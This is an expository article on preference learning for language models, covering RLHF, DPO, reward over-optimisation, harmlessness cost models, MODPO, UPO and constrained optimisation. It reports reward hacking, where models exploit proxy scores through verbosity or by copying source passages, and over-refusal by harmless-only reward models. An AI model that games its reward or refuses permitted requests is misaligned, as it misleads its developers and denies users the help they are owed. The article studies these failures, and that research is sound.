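# Holding secondary objectives in language-model preference learning: constrained optimisation and controllable generation

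## Preference learning and the objectives it leaves out

Preference learning is a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict text, and then usually learns to imitate example answers. Neither stage teaches it which of two fluent answers people would prefer. In preference learning, people, or another model used in their place, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the chosen kind more likely. This training maximises the *primary objective*, which is usually how much people prefer an answer or how much it helps them.

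Developers almost always want a model to do more than satisfy preferences. A children's tutor has to stay at a ten-year-old's reading level. A public chatbot must not help anyone make a poison, even if the user wants it to. A property that the developer wants to maintain or improve besides preference is called a *secondary objective*. The simplest approach, *pure preference optimisation*, is to train on a single preference signal, with no separate term, limit or control for secondary objectives. It is the baseline for every other method.

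### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. Each holds a prompt, two answers, and a mark against the answer that somebody preferred. To learn from them, researchers need an assumption about how hidden quality turns into visible choices, and most of them borrow the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend on nothing but the gap between their scores:

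$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to pick either answer. They pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Scores of 1 and 2 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 102, which makes it awkward to set a limit on the score.

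A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

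The language model then trains against that score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this process drifts into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. So developers charge for the drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the *reference model*, and maximise

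$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π's distribution of answers has moved from π_ref's. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The second term is the *KL penalty*. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref, even when moving further would increase the reward.

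### How DPO drops the reward model

RLHF works, but it is cumbersome. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim at the same optimum with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalised objective above. For any reward *r*, the best possible model has an exact formula (a close relative of it holds under a constraint):

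$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), this requires a rise of only about 5% per token.

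As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the gap between two scores counts there, both answers share a prompt, and so both carry the same β log Z(x), which cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices that needs only the probabilities from two language models. This is the step at which the separate reward model drops out. Replace the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, π_θ, fit it to the recorded choices as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

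$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the effect is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The reward is implicit in the language model, as β times the log ratio of its probability for an answer to the reference model's. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two. They also judge DPO to be more sensitive than RLHF to noisy labels and weaker on prompts unlike its training data.

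### Conflict, confounding and absence

Harmlessness is the standard example of a secondary objective that conflicts with the primary one. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions will find the full answer more helpful than a refusal. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful output, while training on both datasets produced an assistant that was still very helpful and much less harmful.

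Combining the helpful and harmless parts of that data can also make a reward model less accurate. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part, or both. The harmless-only models favoured refusal almost everywhere. On one benchmark they chose correctly 98.67% of the time when a request called for refusal, but only 5.76% of the time when it called for an answer. The mixed models often did worse than models trained on one part alone. On a set of trick comparisons, where the superficially helpful answer is wrong, harmless-only models chose correctly 74% of the time, helpful-only models 23%, and mixed models 21%. The 74% may partly reflect a general preference for less forthcoming answers, which happen to be correct in these comparisons, since the same models got only 18% of an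 easy set of chat comparisons right. Either way, the harmlessness data had little apparent effect on the mixed models' accuracy on the trick comparisons. The base models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are very small by present standards, and larger models may be better able to learn both objectives.

Length is a different problem because the comparisons confound it with quality. Annotators may choose longer answers without preferring length itself, since longer answers often cover more, and a model can then raise its score by writing more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) measured how much of DPO's implicit reward a linear fit to answer length could explain. Length explained much more of the reward for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. DPO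 tends to lengthen answers, and a developer who wants shorter ones may agree with what people prefer and object only to the length bias recorded with it.

Other properties, such as reading level and output format, are absent from the labels. If both answers in every pair are written for adults, fitting those pairs better does not bring the model closer to writing for a ten-year-old. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, call precise control of reading level infeasible under DPO without costly new labelling. A readability formula can grade any single answer, but the DPO loss has no term for that grade, which is a real obstacle. The paper also proves that recovering a complete ranking of the possible answers from pairwise labels takes an impractical number of comparisons, but this matters less because no developer needs the complete ranking.

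### One verdict and no limit

Pure preference optimisation does not maintain secondary objectives, first because the labels contain too little information. A person comparing two answers weighs accuracy, tone, safety and length, but the label records only which answer they preferred, not how they traded these off. Badrinath and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks for the worst profanities and the "chosen" reply is a rambling complaint about human stupidity that neither meets the request nor declines it. Raising the probability of that reply teaches a model nothing useful about how much profanity its developer will accept.

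In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single combined judgement (61.65%). Separate labels therefore give a cleaner signal, but agreement in the high sixties is still modest for a choice between two options.

The loss also contains no *limit*, a number that harm or length must stay below. It could hardly include one, because preference scores have no fixed zero. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. A prompt with two acceptable answers and a prompt with two dangerous ones can therefore produce the same label and the same score gap, so no threshold on the score can establish that an answer is safe.

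The KL penalty depends on how much the model moves in total, whatever the direction, so it doesn't limit specific changes in behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a small, well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

### Over-optimisation

A developer who relies on the reward model to cover the secondary objective risks *over-optimisation*, in which training pushes the learned score so far that the quality it stands for gets worse. This happens because the score is an approximation, and hard optimisation tends to favour outputs that it rates too highly.

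Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect with care. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised a language model against each proxy, and asked the gold model what had become of the real quality. They optimised by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

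$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and by *d* = *a*/*b* the whole gain has gone. The team chose that formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and it held. That is better evidence than a good fit after the fact.

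In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the drift sooner but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Gao, posting on the Alignment Forum as leogao, noted a more basic limitation. The experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. With real annotators, that mismatch would add to the effect measured here.

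Optimising an imperfect score does not always produce the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is off by a constant still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Some random noise is also fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and an independent error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any apparent improvement is real, and true quality still goes up. The damage comes from errors that correlate with something a model can produce more of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetition, verbosity and exaggerated style among the symptoms.

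More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score within reach grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Over that range the data grew 500-fold and √(log *M*) by about 40%. In an idealised model of the problem, they prove that the gain can never exceed

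$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

with *K* the KL budget, *s* the spread of quality among answers, and *p* the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithmic term, a looser budget cannot raise this ceiling and only exposes the model to the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let the budget grow with the logarithm of their data. The slowness is more secure than the exact formula: for the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and never trained a language model against the proxies.

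Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, at seven settings of β, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. With a loose KL budget, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the alternative losses, showed little or no decline, so the effect is not inevitable. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the pairs tracked its win rate, so a developer monitoring only those two measures could not have told when the win rate peaked.

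In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in reinforcement learning on a single Bradley-Terry score. They argue that a single score lets training improve whichever quality it is most sensitive to while the others get worse. Their method scores answers along three dimensions and adds a controller that rebalances them during training. Scoring the qualities separately did not protect them without the controller. When it was removed, the win rate, with GPT-4-turbo as judge, fell from 55.92% after two passes through the prompts to 47.82% after five.

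### Where to enforce a secondary objective

The developer of the children's tutor can control its reading level in four ways. The first is to change the *training signal* by adding a readability score to what training already maximises, as Badrinath and colleagues do with their auxiliary rewards. The second is to set a *constraint*, making answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average grade level below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets out this form for harm, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* whose score rises as answers get more harmful. The third is to add a *control input*, which lets the level be chosen when the model is used. The model learns to follow a token or number that comes with the prompt and states the level, so one model can serve both a ten-year-old and a graduate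 student. The fourth is to steer the model towards simpler words during *decoding*, the step at which a finished model selects its words, which requires no retraining.

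## Measuring the secondary objective and adding it to the training signal

To hold a secondary objective, a developer first needs a score for it. Developers often use the same score to train the model and to evaluate it, so an error in the score can distort both the training and the evaluation. Harmlessness is the hardest common case because no formula can compute it, and *Safe RLHF* used separate labels and a separate model for it.

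### Separate labels and a cost model

The crowdworkers on that project checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and marked it unsafe if it posed a risk in any category and safe otherwise. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Annotators found it hard to keep the two judgements apart, so the researchers wrote guides explaining the distinction and retained only 70 of roughly 200 candidates after a test. Annotators then agreed more on the separate judgements than on a single combined one. The researchers also spot-checked a tenth of the labels, and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but under 80% of the combined ones.

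Rankings alone would produce an ordinary preference model, whose scores have no fixed zero. The safe and unsafe marks supply one. Imagine an answer *y*₀ that sits exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for harm as it does for preference, the chance that an answer *y* counts as more harmful than *y*₀ is

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

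Training should make this probability high when the crowdworkers marked *y* unsafe, and low when they marked it safe. Writing *s* = +1 for unsafe and *s* = −1 for safe covers both cases with the single expression σ(*s* · *C*(*x*, *y*)), and nobody has to write the boundary answer. The full loss adds this to the usual ranking term, with *y*₊ as the more harmful answer of a pair and *y*₋ as the less harmful one:

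$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_+\,C(x,y_+)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_-\,C(x,y_-)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose both answers to a prompt are unsafe and the cost model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The loss is 0.49. Subtracting 4 from each cost keeps the ranking but puts both answers below zero, which marks them as safe, and the loss rises to 4.49. The same shift would leave a reward model's loss unchanged. Because the cost model's loss penalises the shift, zero has the same meaning for every prompt, and a developer can set a limit on the score.

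The researchers trained one cost model in each of three rounds, then a unified one on evenly balanced data from all three. The unified model ranked 70.44% of test pairs correctly and correctly classified 85.83% of answers as safe or unsafe by the sign of their cost. The ranking figure is about as good as one could hope for, given how often the crowdworkers disagreed. The classification figure is harder to trust. Classification accuracy was 95.62% in the first round, when about half the answers in the data were unsafe, and 85.88% in the third, when only about 11% were, according to the pair counts in the published version of *Safe RLHF*. If the test set had the same mix, labelling every answer safe would have scored 89%. A cost model gets less informative as the language model gets safer, unless the test data still include a fair share of harmful answers.

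The rankings still matter once the zero point is set. When the researchers instead used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. A classifier is trained to put each answer on the correct side of the line between safe and unsafe, which does little to teach it how far over the line an answer is. Training needs that distance to improve answers by degrees.

### Formulas, classifiers and language-model judges

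Other properties need no crowdworkers. A few lines of code can count words, check an output format or estimate a reading grade. Badrinath and colleagues turned a standard grade estimate *g*(*y*) into a reward for text aimed at younger pupils:

$$r_{\text{read}}(y) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{9 - g(y)}{5},\ 0\right),\ 1\right)$$

Text at a ninth-grade reading level or above scores 0, text at a fourth-grade level or below scores 1, and text at grade 6.5 scores 0.5. The check takes almost no compute, always gives the same text the same grade, and uses a unit teachers understand. But grade formulas measure surface features such as word and sentence length, so a muddled explanation in short words and sentences still scores well.

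For safety, Badrinath and colleagues used an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, which estimates the probability of six kinds of offensive content. They used its scores both as the training reward and to evaluate the results. They defend this as the most direct way to see whether their method optimises the reward it is given, and they are right about that. But good scores don't establish that the answers became safer, because a model over-optimised against the classifier would also score well.

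Learned scores for narrow properties have predictable loopholes. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained models to answer questions from a Wikipedia passage, with separate scores for factual errors and missing information. When one of these scores was weighted most heavily, some models learned to copy the passage. Copied text contains few errors and omits little, so it scores well even though it doesn't usefully answer the question.

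The remaining option is to use a strong language model as the judge. In *Safe RLHF*, both GPT-4 and human evaluators rated the final model against the one it started from, on the Elo scale used in chess. They nearly agreed on harmlessness, with a gain of 268 points from GPT-4 and 238 from people. On helpfulness, GPT-4 gave a gain of 245 points and people gave 364. Under the Elo formula, these gains correspond to winning 80% and 89% of comparisons, so the researchers overstate the agreement when they call the two sets of ratings almost consistent. Some models also can't be used to judge certain answers. Zhou and colleagues had to use an older model to judge the helpfulness of answers to dangerous prompts because the task violated GPT-4's content policy.

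Like any preference label, a judge's comparison of two answers also has the weakness that it ranks them without giving either an absolute score. Such a judge is useful as an independent check on training that uses a cost model or a formula, but much less useful for measuring the quantity being constrained.

### Relabelling and mixing preference data

The least invasive way to use the score is to relabel the training data and leave the algorithm unchanged. A developer can mark the answer with the better combined score as the winner of each pair. SafeDPO, a constrained method, swaps the labels in any pair where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Relabelling takes little work, but the new labels still record only which answer won, not by how much.

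The other option is to train on helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs together. If the two sets rank the same answers in opposite orders, their loss terms push the model in opposite directions. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked this conflict in DPO training on preferences from people who disagreed. Training raised the reward margin on pairs that reflected the majority's view, while the margin on minority pairs stayed negative and fell further.

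A developer can weight the two DPO losses, but this does not produce the weighted sum of the two objectives. If one answer leads another by 4 points on harmlessness and trails it by 1 on helpfulness, weighting the scores equally puts it ahead by 1.5. Weighting the losses equally instead averages the predicted probabilities of choosing it, which are 98% and 27%. The average is 63%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.5. Because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, mixing the losses discounts the strongest judgements, which are often the ones that matter most in safety work.

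### Fixed weighting

Fixed weighting combines the scores themselves. With *r* for the reward model, *C* for the cost model and a weight ν that the developer picks before training, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weight sets the exchange rate between reward and cost. At ν = 2, an answer must gain two points of reward to make up for one extra point of cost. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) calls this weighted sum the classical approach to conflicting objectives. It is appealing because the combined score is a single number, which any RLHF system can maximise without modification. A developer who is unsure which weight to use trains several models with different weights and compares their trade-offs. The best of these models approximate the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes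 in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

Each point on the front requires a full run of reinforcement learning, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a version of DPO that could produce these points instead.

### MODPO

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, repeats the DPO derivation with a combined reward. Let μ be the weight on the preference reward *r*, and 1 − μ the weight on an auxiliary score *R*, which might be a readability reward or the negative of a cost. The best model for the combination satisfies

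$$\mu\, r(x,y) + (1-\mu)\, R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solve this for *r* and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward Z(x) cancels as it did in DPO, and what is left is a loss that needs only preference pairs and a score *R* for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\mu} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\mu} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

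The last term is a margin. If the preferred answer also has the better auxiliary score, the model must favour it by more than the preference label alone requires. If the rejected answer has the better score, the margin changes sign and the model can favour the preferred answer by less, or not at all. Implementing this takes two more lines of code than DPO.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model and training at six weights. To make the measurement fair, they relabelled the data using two existing models as a substitute for human judgement. MODPO produced a front at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the same combined reward. It was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily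 finds the strategy of refusing. It consistently beat training on mixed data with weighted losses. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours, against 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The evaluation used only automatic scorers, and the question-answering experiments used the same reward models for training and testing.

### The objection to MODPO's gradient

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO breaks down when the auxiliary score and the preference label conflict. Leaving out the weights, each update moves the model in the direction that raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, multiplied by

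$$\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big] - \big[R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big]\Big)$$

where r̂ is the model's implicit reward. This factor is always positive. So the update favours the labelled winner even if the auxiliary score says the loser is far better, and the only thing a large conflict can do is shrink the update. At the start of training the implicit rewards are equal. If the auxiliary score favours the loser by 5, the factor is σ(−5), or about 0.007, where plain DPO would have 0.5. The pair has almost no influence, and what little it has is in the wrong direction.

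This is correct for one labelled pair, with a small qualification. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that DPO can lower the probabilities of both answers, so an update that raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's may still make the preferred answer less likely than before.

It does not follow that MODPO cannot learn from the auxiliary score, because preference labels are noisy. Call the answers A and B, and suppose that B is better by 5 on the auxiliary score while 70% of people choose A. In 30% of labels, then, B is the winner. For those the factor is σ(5), or 0.993, and the update towards B is nearly at full strength. If *p* is the share of labels that favour A, and *d* is A's lead over B in implicit reward, the average push towards A is

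$$p\,\sigma(-5-d) - (1-p)\,\sigma(5+d) = p - \sigma(5+d)$$

At the start, when *d* is zero, this is 0.70 − 0.993, or about −0.29. The model moves towards B until *d* is about −4.15. The 4.15 is B's 5-point auxiliary lead minus the 0.85 points that a 70% majority is worth for A, which is the trade-off the developer asked for. The rare labels cause most of this movement because the margin gives them most of the weight.

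Zhou and colleagues label pairs at random, an extreme case in which *p* is one half and the labels carry no information about quality. The preference terms then cancel, and the model settles where its implicit reward gap equals the auxiliary gap. MODPO can therefore optimise a score for which no preference data exist, so the objection does not hold in general.

When the labels all agree, so that *p* is 1, training always pushes towards A, however weakly, and no auxiliary score can reverse this. Real datasets are closer to this case than the algebra suggests, because most pairs receive a single label and so appear in one order only. The opposing labels then have to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, and MODPO depends on the model to generalise between them. Badrinath and colleagues have found a weakness with sparse or unanimous data, but they overstate it by describing a complete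 breakdown.

### UPO

Their own method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), avoids pairs for the auxiliary score altogether. It keeps an ordinary preference loss and adds a second term that imitates answers from the dataset, giving more weight to those with good auxiliary scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\, A(x,y)\right) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

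Here *V*(*x*) is a small network's estimate of the usual auxiliary score for answers to this prompt. The difference *A*, called the *advantage*, is positive for answers that score above that estimate. An answer's weight depends on its own score, not on whether it won a comparison, so a rejected answer written in plain language can gain probability. The constant γ sets the strength of the term, and α sets how sharply the term distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

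The method never generates text during training, and the extra computation takes at most 0.4% of the training time. However, it can only promote answers already in the data, which limits its use for a tutor if nobody in the dataset wrote for ten-year-olds. Badrinath and colleagues prove that a version of the objective has the right optimum, but the proof doesn't directly cover the loss they train, which measures the distance to the ideal auxiliary model with the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

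They tested UPO on five models, three from the Pythia family (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion), with data from three public preference datasets. The auxiliary reward was 95% safety and 5% readability. As a base they used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The comparison included four methods that also trained on the auxiliary reward: MODPO and three forms of reinforcement learning on stored data, of which DRO-V and an adapted version of PPO did best. These are the averages over the five models:

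| Method | Judge prefers it to the dataset's chosen answer (%) | Safety violations, riskiest tenth of prompts (%) | Readability reward | Mean grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before preference training | 29.4 | 36.2 | 0.49 | 7.60 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 50.2 | 0.31 | 8.68 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7 | 0.27 | 9.09 |
| MODPO | 22.1 | 46.8 | 0.32 | 8.71 |
| Adapted PPO | 29.4 | 37.1 | 0.41 | 8.27 |
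| DRO-V | 29.6 | 39.2 | 0.47 | 7.72 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 28.2 | 0.51 | 7.46 |

A violation is a harm category in which the toxicity classifier rates the model's answer worse than the chosen answer. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had to combine safety, helpfulness and brevity in a single verdict, so the first column does not measure the primary objective alone.

UPO clearly beats DPO, KTO and MODPO. Some of its lead comes from the Pythia models, on which DPO and KTO produced rambling answers. In the tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, their median answer was more than five times as long as the chosen one. But UPO also leads on LLaMA-13B in the fairest comparison with MODPO, where both methods use DPO as the base. UPO had violations of 27.0% against MODPO's 46.8%, and a readability reward of 0.43 against 0.29.

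Preference training made the models harder to read and less safe by these measures than the supervised model in the top row, and UPO mostly undid that. Compared with the supervised model, UPO's improvement in safety is solid, but its improvement in reading level is within the margin of error. The settings suggest that this is because readability barely affects the training weights. The published code multiplies the advantage by 0.5 before taking the exponential, and readability is worth 5% of the reward, so the most readable answer possible gets only about 2.5% more weight than the least readable. For reading level, the second term is therefore close to plain imitation of the dataset, which is how the supervised model learned. A run with every weight set to 1 would show how much the advantage contributes. When the researchers gave readability the whole auxiliary reward, LLaMA-13B reached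 a mean grade of 6.98, against 7.55 for its supervised version, so the mechanism can work if the score carries enough weight.

The same arithmetic makes a vanishing gradient an unlikely explanation for MODPO's poor results. The auxiliary reward runs from 0 to 1, so two answers can differ by at most 1, and the factor in the gradient starts no lower than σ(−1), or 0.27. The updates cannot have vanished unless the researchers scaled the reward up several times over. The readability margin, at most 0.05, was probably too small to have a noticeable effect. The preference labels also slightly favoured less readable answers, which were chosen in 54.1% of pairs. Badrinath and colleagues offer another reason why their results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, who had reward models trained on expert labels from the dataset they used.

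### What a weight leaves open

In all of these methods, the developer can set the weight on an objective but not the level it should reach. To check how well the weight predicts the level, Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with UPO at a range of weights. The correlation between an objective's weight and its score was 0.75 for readability and 0.48 for safety. For the adapted version of PPO, the correlation for readability was −0.24, so text tended to be harder to read when readability had more weight.

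Even with perfect optimisation, a fixed weight on the secondary objective does not guarantee a fixed level of it. Suppose a prompt has one harmless answer and one harmful one, equally likely under the reference model, with β at 1. The harmful answer scores 2 points higher on both reward and cost. A weight ν of 2.47 on the cost reduces its probability to 5%. If the developer then retrains the reward model and the harmful answer's lead in reward grows from 2 points to 4, its probability at the same weight is 28%. Changing the mix of prompts or β can have a similar effect.

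A developer can search for the right weight by training, measuring and adjusting. At the training times Zhou and colleagues report for their safety experiment, trying six weights takes 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. That is manageable for a model with 7 billion parameters, but larger models need more compute, and the developer has to search again whenever the data or the scores change. In *Safe RLHF*, none of seven fixed weights did as well as a weight that was adjusted during training.

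A weight is also hard to choose, because few people could say how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. A product team might more easily write down a limit, such as "no more than one harmful answer in a thousand". *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural exchange rate. The developer sets a minimum level for each secondary objective, and the method maximises the primary one subject to those minimums.

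## Writing the secondary objective as a constraint

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The developer chooses a number τ that the average cost must not exceed, and the problem is to find the most helpful model that complies:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,C(x,y)\,] \le \tau$$

The first part is the ordinary RLHF objective. Both averages run over the developer's prompts and the answers the model samples for them. A property that should stay high, such as readability, fits the same form with its sign reversed.

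### Constrained Markov decision processes

The constrained form comes from reinforcement learning, whose standard setting is the Markov decision process. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *constrained Markov decision process* has several reward functions, and the policy must maximise the expected total of one while keeping those of the others above set thresholds.

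In this setting, a language model's action can be either a single token, with the prompt and the text so far as the state, or the whole answer. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use the whole answer, which is simpler and loses nothing when only finished answers are scored. Their constraint needn't concern harm; in their main example, a developer maximises what one population prefers while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum average score on its own preferences.

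A limit on an absolute score needs a score with a fixed zero. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model gets its zero from labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a margin. Any shift in the scores that depends only on the prompt cancels when the two averages are subtracted, so a scorer trained only on comparisons is good enough. But a model can score well above a very harmful reference model and still be harmful.

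### The Lagrangian and its dual

Gradient training needs a single number to improve, and a constrained problem has an objective and a condition. The *Lagrangian* combines them by charging for violations:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\,C(x,y)\,] - \tau\big)$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is zero or positive. The last term penalises the model when it is over the limit and rewards it when it is under.

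Suppose an opponent sees the model and then picks λ to make *L* as small as possible. If the model breaks the limit, the opponent can drive *L* towards minus infinity by raising λ without end. If the model complies, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. Finding the model that maximises *L* against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

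The *dual function* reverses the order. It takes λ first and gives the value of the best model for that λ:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

*D*(λ) is at least the best value of the constrained problem, because the best compliant model is one of the candidates, and its score is its objective value plus a constraint term that is zero or more. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the lowest bound is the most informative. When the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum, the problem has *strong duality*, and a search over one number λ can replace a search under a constraint.

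Strong duality holds here partly because two models can be mixed by tossing a coin to choose which one writes each answer. The mixture's expected reward and expected cost are the averages of the two models' values, and its KL divergence is no larger than the average of theirs. The best achievable objective is therefore a concave function of the limit, so a straight line with slope λ can touch its graph from above at any point.

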